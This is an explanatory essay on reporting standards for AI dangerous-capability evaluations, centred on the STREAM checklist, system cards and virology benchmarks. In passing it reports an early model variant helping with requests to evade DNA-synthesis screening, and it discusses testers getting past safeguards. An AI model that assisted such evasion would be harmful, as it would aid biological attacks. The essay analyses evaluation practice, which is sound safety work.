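# Documentation standards for AI safety evaluation reports and their effect on reasoning

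## Safety evaluation reports and three kinds of quality

In a safety evaluation report, the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, what it found and what it decided to do about it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others publish these reports alongside new models. Most of the testing happens inside the company before the model is released, so outsiders depend heavily on the report to judge how dangerous the model is. Developers differ a great deal in what they disclose, so several groups have published reporting standards, often in the form of checklists, that set out what a report must or should contain.

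### How a test result reaches a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A simple example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, made it with the Center for AI Safety. It consists of hard multiple-choice virology questions with images, many about practical laboratory work.

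Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how such a test leads to a decision. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has fewer. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT. A score means little without a comparison, so testers collect a baseline, often from human experts who answer the same questions. Here the experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, and the model scored more than two and a half times that average.

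A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Refusals are a common problem because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses can look just like one that does not know the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, though even that version sometimes refused. Small choices in the set-up matter too. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard differences of that size as meaningful, which seems right, and the gap between the models and the experts is far larger.

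The developer then compares its evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it has said will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic wrote that it could not tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, and treated the model as though it does. It released the model with safeguards that include classifiers (filters that watch conversations and block dangerous ones), controls on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways round the filters, and protection of the model's weights against theft. OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2025, when it applied its "High" biology threshold to GPT-5 while saying in the *GPT-5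 System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The 58% score appears to have had little effect on the release decision. Earlier Claude models had already beaten the experts and carried CB-1 safeguards, so any score above 22% would almost certainly have led to the same release. The open question in September was whether Mythos 5.1 reached a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that can stand in for the few specialists able to develop novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that it did not, relying heavily on people who had tried to plan attacks or solve research problems with the model's help. They found that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment.

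Other results have had more effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules then required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. A result can also change the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model is asked for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI in a private interim report, before any public document existed, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request.

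### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

These documents grew out of a much smaller one, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in 2019 as a structured description to accompany a trained machine-learning model. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, the card was to list the model's version, intended and out-of-scope uses, evaluation data and metrics, ethical considerations and known limitations. Prospective users could then judge whether the model suited their purpose. The format spread widely, but people filled it in unevenly. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that the evaluation and limitations sections were among those most often left blank, according to the same essay.

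A system card, in the strict sense, describes a whole product, which may combine several models with filters, tools and instructions. GPT-5, for example, was a set of models with a router that chose between them. Developers use the name more loosely. Anthropic's system cards cover a new model's abilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it, and much of their content has little to do with how the parts of a product fit together. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* (2025), a commentary from the newsletter site Ignorance.ai, compared the original idea to a "nutrition facts" label. It blamed competitive pressure for the shift away from that idea, with companies now keeping architecture and training data to themselves and writing mostly about safety testing. The name "system card" is therefore a poor guide to what a document contains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and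 colleagues, 2025) uses the convenient term "model report" for all of these documents.

Risk reports are newer, dating from 2025 and 2026. A model report comes out with a single model, while a risk report comes out periodically and covers all of a developer's models together, with the threats they might pose and the safeguards against them. In it, the developer argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers its models and actions as of 15 July; the public version has redactions. Each later system card then explains whether and how the new model changes that assessment. This avoids repetition, and it is hard to see an alternative when releases are so frequent. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes very long commentaries on the cards, sees a drawback. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that a developer who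 argues only about the latest change will keep relying on an old argument after everyone should have stopped believing it, because each change looks small.

Model reports have also become very long. Anthropic's September card has 212 pages, including 31 on catastrophic-risk thresholds. The June card for Claude Fable 5 had 319. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is about 248,000 characters long, or roughly 40,000 words, including the appendices added later in September. In OpenAI's PDF, the assessment of dangerous capabilities does not begin until page 71. The GPT-6.2 card of November puts this material near the front, with the biology on pages 7 to 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 model and system cards along with supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about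 30,700 words.

### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Developers write safety evaluation reports about their own products. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house and brought in outside testers for some. McCaslin and colleagues write that many separate teams run and review tests on aggressive commercial schedules and under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors and misjudgments.

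SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate the pace. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. That left SecureBio a week to finish testing the launch candidates and OpenAI four days to act on the final report.

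Some published reports contain errors. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication because the quotation came from a different model. It corrected figures that carried the wrong model name in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after release. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test. None of these errors affects a threshold decision, and the companies deserve credit for logging them publicly. Haste is a plausible cause, but long technical documents contain errors even when nobody is rushing.

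McCaslin and colleagues have in mind readers in governments and independent experts, who need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Regulators are also an audience, since Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The public readers who study a card closely and write about it seem to be few, and even they skip parts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, remarks that at 319 pages some things have to be passed over. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he did his best to skip whatever looked as expected.

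Comparing two reports is harder still. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and that when they share a benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. For example, on the VCT, SecureBio reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. But SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, Anthropic used a version of the model that seldom refuses, and the two organisations quote slightly different expert baselines (21.6% and 22.1%). The gap between the scores therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's model knows more virology.

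### Reporting, evaluation and reasoning

People who call a safety report good or bad may mean any of three things. Reporting quality is how fully and clearly the report describes what the developer did and found. Evaluation quality is how well the tests measure what they are meant to measure. Reasoning quality is how well the conclusions follow from the evidence, once the author has taken rival explanations and uncertainty into account. A report can be strong in one of these and weak in another, as an invented case shows.

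Suppose a developer must decide whether its model, Heron, could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and it writes a report with excellent reporting but no other strengths. The report gives the number of questions, the full prompts, the exact model version, the number of runs, the margin of error and how the developer recruited its human experts. Heron scored 31% and the experts 40%. But the questions come from a textbook chapter on how to classify viruses, and the developer tested a version of Heron that refuses half of them. The developer concludes from the 31% that Heron cannot help a beginner. An attentive reader can see that this is wrong, but could not without such complete disclosure.

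In another case, the same developer runs an excellent evaluation. Working virologists write new questions about laboratory problems and keep them private. The testers remove Heron's refusals, give it good tools and set no limit on how long it can reason. But the developer publishes only one sentence, claiming that Heron did worse than experts on an internal virology test and therefore poses no risk. Nobody outside can check the test. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a model that knows less than an expert can still greatly help a beginner.

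A report can also reason well when its evidence is poor and poorly described, as long as it claims no more than that evidence supports. In the example of the textbook quiz and the refusing model, the developer might leave out the prompts, the number of questions and the margin of error. But it could still write that a low score might mean ignorance or refusal, that its test cannot tell these apart, and that knowing how to classify viruses is weak evidence of laboratory skill anyway. It would then keep its strongest safeguards until it had a better test.

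Real reports are rarely this clear-cut, though parts of them come close. Anthropic's September card includes a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that escape the screening of orders. Anthropic outlines the five grading criteria and reports that Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen out of ten. It explains that the automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not, draws only a modest conclusion, and plans to drop the test. The evaluation is weak, but the reporting is decent and the reasoning is sensible. Mowshowitz's complaint about the November card concerns its reasoning. He agrees that the new model does not reach CB-2, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. More detail about how Anthropic obtained the existing numbers would not answer that question.

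STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for reports on chemical and biological tests, addresses only reporting quality. They say that it does not assess the underlying evaluations or the interpretation of the risk. This limit is understandable, since an outsider can check whether a report gives the number of questions far more easily than whether its argument holds. But a decision to release a model depends on the argument, so it matters whether a requirement aimed at reporting quality also raises reasoning quality.

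## What reporting checklists ask developers to disclose

STREAM, published by McCaslin and colleagues in August 2025, is a good guide to what a reporting standard can require because it gives a minimum answer, a reason and a model answer for every criterion. Its eight authors include staff of SecureBio and METR, which both test AI models for dangerous abilities, and of Stanford University and the research group GovAI. The three lead authors each wrote a draft, starting from an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti, and then merged the drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and the leading AI companies. Five people also tried a late version on two real reports to see whether their scores would agree.

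The companies' involvement probably made the checklist easier to adopt, but it also let people from the organisations under scrutiny help decide what was too burdensome or sensitive to ask.

McCaslin and colleagues call this version 1 and expect to revise it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares three model reports with the checklist, still treated version 1 as current in October 2025. The checklist covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, though McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or to AI systems that improve themselves. IAPS, a policy research institute, has written a separate standard for risks inside the companies. Its *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* combines the requirements of laws in California and New York and of the EU's code of practice. IAPS notes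 that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. When a developer publishes its report only as the model comes out, outsiders can't learn anything from it during such a period of internal use.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

The criteria fall into six categories, which roughly follow the course of an evaluation.

| Category | Number of criteria | Example of what a developer must state |
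|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attacker and weapon the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The score and its margin of error |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test for comparison, and their qualifications |
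| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, so all 28 rarely apply to a single test. Six cover the grading of free-form answers, three for human graders and three for AI graders, and these don't apply to multiple-choice tests. Which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the developer has human scores to compare with. As a result, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

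Each criterion gives partial credit for meeting a "minimum" and "full credit" for more detail. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it recruited them and disclose any likely bias, such as all the experts coming from one research group. This information must appear in the model report itself. A developer that uses someone else's benchmark gets no credit for a baseline described only in the original paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

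Sorting the 28 criteria by the kind of answer they require gives a better idea of how much thought each answer takes than the six categories do. By a rough count, 20 criteria call mainly for facts about the test. Four call for justification, such as why the developer has no human baseline. The last four require the developer to commit to something that could later prove wrong or embarrassing, such as a forecast. The boundaries are loose, since several of the factual criteria also require a short reason for full credit.

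### Criteria that ask for facts

A careful assistant could use the test records to answer most of the factual criteria, such as the number of questions, the answer format, the model version and the graders' qualifications, without having an opinion on whether the model is dangerous. These facts mainly help readers, who can use them to check a conclusion. In the invented case of Heron, full disclosure let an attentive reader see the developer's error but did not prevent it.

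Some facts are harder to supply, and finding them can expose a problem. A developer that used an AI model to grade answers must say whether it compared the grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. In STREAM's example answer, three microbiologists regrade a tenth of the responses, and their grades correlate with the automatic ones at about 0.8. If refusals affected a test, the developer should say how much, for instance by giving the number of questions the model refused. If Heron's developer had never counted refusals, counting them now would show that the model had declined half the quiz, and the developer might reconsider what a score of 31% means.

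A developer can usually get credit for admitting that it didn't do the work. If it never checked its automatic grader, a brief explanation still earns full credit. The same goes for tests under alternative conditions, such as with and without web search. McCaslin and colleagues designed the checklist this way to avoid asking safety teams for significantly more effort than a rigorous evaluation already takes. As a result, the checklist mostly reveals missing work and seldom requires anyone to do it.

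#### A margin of error, worked through

One of the factual criteria is a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. In an example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The score is uncertain because those questions are a sample of all the similar questions the testers might have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

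The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, produces this range. Let p be the share of correct answers (0.83), n the number of questions (100) and z the value that corresponds to 95% confidence (1.96). The two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With these numbers, p + z²/2n is 0.849. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.00141 + 0.00010), or 0.076. The divisor is 1.038. The lower end is (0.849 − 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or about 0.74, and the upper end is (0.849 + 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or about 0.89.

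If a rival model scores 87, the same formula gives it an interval of 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the gap. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the gap of 4 points has a standard error of √(0.00141 + 0.00113), or about 5 points. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +14, so the rival could easily be the weaker model. With the same two percentages, each model would have to answer about 610 questions before the interval excluded zero.

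Usually both models answer the same questions, which allows a sharper comparison. The best case for the rival is that it got everything right that the first model did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, each of those four disagreements would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Even in this best case the evidence is weak, but ISED goes slightly too far when it says that there might be no statistical reason to believe that one model is better. With nothing else to go on, it would be sensible to favour the model that scored 87, but with little confidence.

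A developer can nonetheless report an interval without much thought about what it covers. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs a different calculation. If a model gives almost the same answers every time it takes a 100-question test, an interval based only on repeated runs will be very narrow, yet a fresh set of questions might still shift the score by several points. Under STREAM, the evaluator chooses the measure, so either interval could earn credit.

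Neither interval covers faults in the test itself. If Heron's developer had asked ten times as many textbook questions, its estimate would have been much more precise, but the test would still have measured the wrong thing.

### Criteria that ask for justification

For each test, the developer must describe the threat it is testing for, including the type of attacker, the route to harm and the abilities that would make a model useful to the attacker. Full credit requires a brief argument that the test is a suitable measure, along with any major limitations. STREAM gives an example answer about a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The example identifies laboratory technique as a major barrier for such people, so a model that can troubleshoot experiments at PhD level would be worrying. It also lists a limitation of the test, which leaves out pathogens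 that people have used as weapons.

That answer would be hard to write for Heron's textbook quiz. The developer would have to explain how knowing the classification of viruses helps a beginner make one, and trying to explain this might be enough to show the developer that it had picked the wrong test. This is probably the best reason to think a reporting criterion can improve reasoning, because having to write an argument down makes the gap in it obvious to the writer.

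A developer can also avoid the effort by pasting the same paragraph into report after report. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies save time by reusing the threat descriptions in their published safety policies, and their three-page template contains a sentence with a blank for the "brief justification". The reused paragraph may still be true, since the main threats don't change with every model, but a developer can include it without having thought about it recently.

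A developer that reports no human baseline must likewise explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that a human trial was infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it would have been uninformative, for example because weaker models already far outperform experts. For full credit, the developer must support its reason, perhaps with an estimated cost. The example answer from McCaslin and colleagues cites US export controls, under which approval for each technical area would take six to twelve months. A reader could check that claim, unlike a bare statement that human testing was impractical.

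The developer must then offer another way to interpret the score. A company whose model is behind the leaders can compare it with a more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that as the models used for comparison improve, a developer can keep reporting that its own is no worse than others while all of them become more dangerous. A developer can instead ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them, though their numbers are also matters of judgment.

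The most important justification links the results to the overall conclusion. At minimum, the developer must state its conclusion about risk and how that conclusion affected its decisions. For full credit, it must also explain how much each evaluation contributed to the conclusion and describe any other important evidence. In the sample answer, a study of beginners is the primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark is supporting evidence.

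This criterion would be one of the more useful ones for Claude Mythos 5.1. The virology score had little influence on that release, so a report could describe the test perfectly and still mislead readers about what mattered to the release. The criterion corrects for that, but it is one of only a few in STREAM that cover more than benchmarks.

### Criteria that ask for commitments

The criteria that come closest to testing a developer's reasoning require the developer to say what would have changed its mind. One of them, applied to each test, requires the developer to say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, explain the reasons for them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

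In STREAM's example answer, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. An AI model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help, because choosing from a list is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and leads to more testing, since a model may pass the easier test without being able to give expert help.

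The criterion would require Heron's developer to justify treating a score below the experts' as proof of safety, which it could not do.

However, a developer can avoid giving ranges and still earn full credit by saying that a test does not contribute significantly to its safety assessment. Sometimes this is true, as it may be for a virology test that every recent Claude model has passed. But a developer could say the same of every benchmark in the report, and a scorer who looked at one test at a time would find nothing wrong.

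A second criterion is harder to avoid because it applies to the conclusion as a whole. The developer must state what evidence could have "falsified" its conclusion. In the model answer, the company shares its conditions with the British and American government institutes before testing. It will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. The five include a gain of at least 30 percentage points for beginners who use the model, and scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks. Mowshowitz essentially requested this information when he asked Anthropic what higher number would have changed its mind on CB-2.

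A good answer takes thought, because the developer has to imagine results it did not get and decide how it would have interpreted them. Heron's developer could give a poor answer with little effort by writing that it would have reconsidered if Heron had scored 95%. That appears to meet the minimum requirement, and a reader would need to know how little the quiz measures to see that the threshold is badly chosen.

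McCaslin and colleagues recommend pre-specification to guard against developers changing their conditions after seeing the results, and note that other sciences widely adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Yet on a literal reading, a developer needs only to state whether it registered its conditions in advance to get full credit, since the template offers both "was" and "was not". A company that made up its conditions after seeing the results, and admitted it, could score as well as one that committed itself beforehand. The admission is useful to readers, but a full score is not evidence of pre-specification because the checklist judges only reporting.

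Forecasts expose a developer to a different risk, since events can prove them wrong. STREAM calls for developers to state how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. A developer that releases the weights must also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead. For full credit, the developer must explain its forecast and estimate when the model might reach an important threshold. The sample answer predicts an improvement of about 1.3 times within three to four months, which anyone could compare with later results. But the criterion also accepts qualitative forecasts, and a statement that performance will probably improve somewhat is almost impossible to prove wrong.

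The last of the four concerns disagreement. At minimum, the developer must say whether the evaluation raised any notable uncertainties or disputes. For full credit, it must also summarize them and explain how it dealt with them. In the model answer, three of eight safety staff dissent, an outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the chief executive keeps the original risk level but orders an earlier retest.

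A developer can easily claim that there were no disagreements, and outsiders would struggle to check. If there were none, the developer can still get full credit by explaining how it would have handled them. The criterion may have more effect inside the company, because an employee who objected to a decision would know if the published report denied the disagreement, and a manager about to sign the report would be aware of that. It is hard to say how often this changes what people write.

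### Dangerous details and attestation

Complete disclosure would sometimes help an attacker. Test questions about biological weapons can contain parts of a recipe, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it again. Even a vague report may create an "attention hazard" by pointing malicious people to a promising idea. These are strong reasons for secrecy, and they apply to the tests outsiders would most like to check.

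Developers can remove hazardous details and still disclose a good deal about a test. STREAM's model answer for a sample question removes the pathogen, the gene and every step of the protocol, but readers still learn what kind of task it was, how long the high-scoring answer was, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. ISED recommends a similar approach for whole datasets, in which evaluators describe how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps invent harmless examples, without releasing the originals.

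When editing isn't enough, McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation. The developer gives the omitted details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. The developer then loses no credit for the omission. Without an arrangement like this, readers could not tell whether a company withheld details to protect the public or to hide a poor test.

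An attestation's reliability depends on the body that makes it, and STREAM requires little more than that the statement be relevant to the withheld information. "We have seen the prompts" is a much weaker claim than "we have seen the prompts and believe they brought out the model's full ability". The developer may also have chosen and paid the attesting body. SecureBio partly addresses this problem by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

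ISED and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also disagree about the default. ISED thinks evaluators should generally maximise transparency and make specific exceptions. For biological tests, the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) instead proposes sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. Evaluators can rarely be confident that a detail is harmless, so this rule would keep much more out of public reports. The Forum's caution seems right for the content of test questions, but it is much less persuasive for the number of questions or the margin of error, which would do little to help anyone make a weapon.

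Some secrecy is meant to keep a test valid rather than to protect the public. Once questions are online, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes high scores much less informative. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore suggests withholding a large share of the questions. An independent body can keep the private questions and compare a model's scores on the two sets, since a model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

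### Other standards

STREAM includes little about who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions, which is the focus of a slightly earlier proposal, Audit Cards. An audit card covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, the evaluators should state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, as well as what would make their findings out of date, such as substantial further training of the model. Stating what would make findings out of date might help with Mowshowitz's worry that a developer will rely on an old safety argument for too long.

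In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the format to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each subject 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account. The overall average was 0.86. The reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three reports gave any information on that last subject, and none gave a full account.

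The sample behind these figures mixes system cards with general technical papers, such as those for Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, whose main purpose was not to report on dangerous abilities. Many of the documents are developers' accounts of their own tests, with no outside evaluator to choose or pay. All 20 are well over a year old. The low score for access is harder to explain away, because the computing power and time behind a test affect its result no matter who runs it. As with STREAM, the scores measure only disclosure, so a report would get full marks on the subject of review for disclosing that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and justifying this.

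Language processing researchers proposed EvalCards in November 2025 as disclosure cards for language model evaluations in general. EvalCards overlap more with STREAM's factual criteria than with its requirements for commitments.

Government guidance has focused on both running tests and reporting them. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. Because it starts with the purpose of a test, it might have led Heron's developer to reject the textbook quiz before anyone wrote a report. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton University comment on the draft, argues that evaluators should aim to measure how reliably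 a model performs as well as how accurately.

Public comments closed on 31 March 2026, but official guidance from that July still links to the initial draft, so the final version had probably not been published by then. On 24 November, NIST released a draft on another kind of evidence, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", as in the new name of NIST's AI centre. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with and without a model's help. These studies are often closer to the real threat than a benchmark is, but STREAM offers only preliminary advice on reporting them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers explain how they chose the task and state its limits, for example that participants worked with a harmless substitute or had days to learn when a real attacker might have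 months.

*Best Practice*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The Network is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to explain why their chosen benchmark measures it. If they change their prompts or scoring, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This makes it harder to try many set-ups and report only the most convenient one.

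The Network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy to score by machine over the ones they care about. Much of this is good advice on evaluation quality, but the document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, the stage at which an evaluator decides what a score means for risk. It also has no equivalent of STREAM's requirement for a falsification condition.

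ISED covers how results are interpreted. Under its standard, evaluators should report confidence intervals, any benchmark that has become too easy to separate the best models, how often humans checked automatic grades, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, which is surprising because developers write most of these reports about their own products.

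ISED also warns that "overly rigid approaches risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation", and says that report templates must stay flexible. It offers no evidence for this, but the concern is reasonable. McCaslin and colleagues also worried about empty compliance, so they made their questions more specific. They asked about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers, rather than asking vaguely how the developer had built a test. Specific questions are harder to dodge and easier to score consistently, but developers can also see from them exactly which sentences to write. A company can truthfully report that two virologists with doctorates wrote its questions and that a third checked the answers, even if all three knew that the questions had little to do with making a weapon.

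## How compliance is scored and enforced

People can check a developer's published safety report against a voluntary standard, the developer's own safety policy or the law. Nobody enforces a voluntary standard such as STREAM. Anyone can score a report against it and publish the result, but a developer that scores badly risks little more than embarrassment. A safety policy states how the company will test its models and what it will do when one reaches a capability threshold. The company itself usually judges whether it has kept these promises, although outsiders can compare the policy with the report and complain. Officials check compliance with the law, and they can demand documents and ask a court to fine the developer.

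The most detailed requirements don't carry the toughest penalties. STREAM is far more detailed than any American state law on AI safety reports, and a developer can meet most of what those laws require of a report with a few summaries.

### Three reports scored with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their best model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

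STREAM appeared in August 2025, so the scores reflect what developers disclosed without it and can't show whether the checklist changed anything. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they knew the purpose of each criterion. People new to the checklist might have scored the reports differently.

For most of the tests, two analysts separately assessed each criterion. They found the relevant passages, marked the criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down a short reason. A criterion counted as satisfied if the report gave all or most of the details that STREAM lists for full credit. All three scorers then reviewed every judgment together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams, invited objections and considered these before finalizing the scores.

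For lack of time, only one analyst did the first round of scoring on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the lowest scores. A second analyst might have spotted a detail or two that the first missed. But all three scorers reviewed the report together, and Google had a chance to object, so a large error is unlikely.

At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to any one test. Across all reports and tests, the best result was full credit on eight of these 23 criteria, partial credit on another eight, and no credit on the remaining seven. Even the best-scoring test in each report fell well below this combined total.

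| Report | Test with the best score | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These totals give a partly met criterion the same weight as a fully met one, and the gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4 is too small to mean much. The variation within OpenAI's report is more interesting, with 11 of 20 criteria met for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Secrecy about the more sensitive questions may explain some of that difference, but some is probably inconsistency, which a checklist is well suited to fix.

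The criteria that nobody met include an example question from the test, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have falsified the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out questions and elicitation details because they could help attackers, contaminate later training data or reveal commercial secrets. These reasons apply less to a falsification condition, which need not reveal anything about a weapon. OpenAI already had internal "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither told readers what combination of results would have changed the overall verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh their evidence as a whole. They recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance and remain free to reinterpret it as new information emerges.

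#### What the missing details concealed

OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks the single correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at solving practical virology problems. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably reached saturation, the point at which scores stop rising even as ability improves.

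OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and it couldn't have mentioned departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might no longer distinguish between strong models. Its early version of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. The underlying fault was in the evaluation, and better reporting could at most have made readers suspicious of the tie.

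Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better, but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. They point out that one of these comparisons is unfair because the virology experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did. It is much harder to find a baseline from people who took the same test under the same conditions.

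Anthropic's report covered 33 private questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. These abilities matter very differently to an attacker. Publishing one question, with the pathogen removed, would have made this much clearer.

Many of the gaps would be easy to fill. A developer could copy the number of questions or the experts' average from the paper that introduced the benchmark. This is a good reason to fill them, but it also means that a developer could raise its STREAM score in an afternoon without changing any tests or thinking harder about the results.

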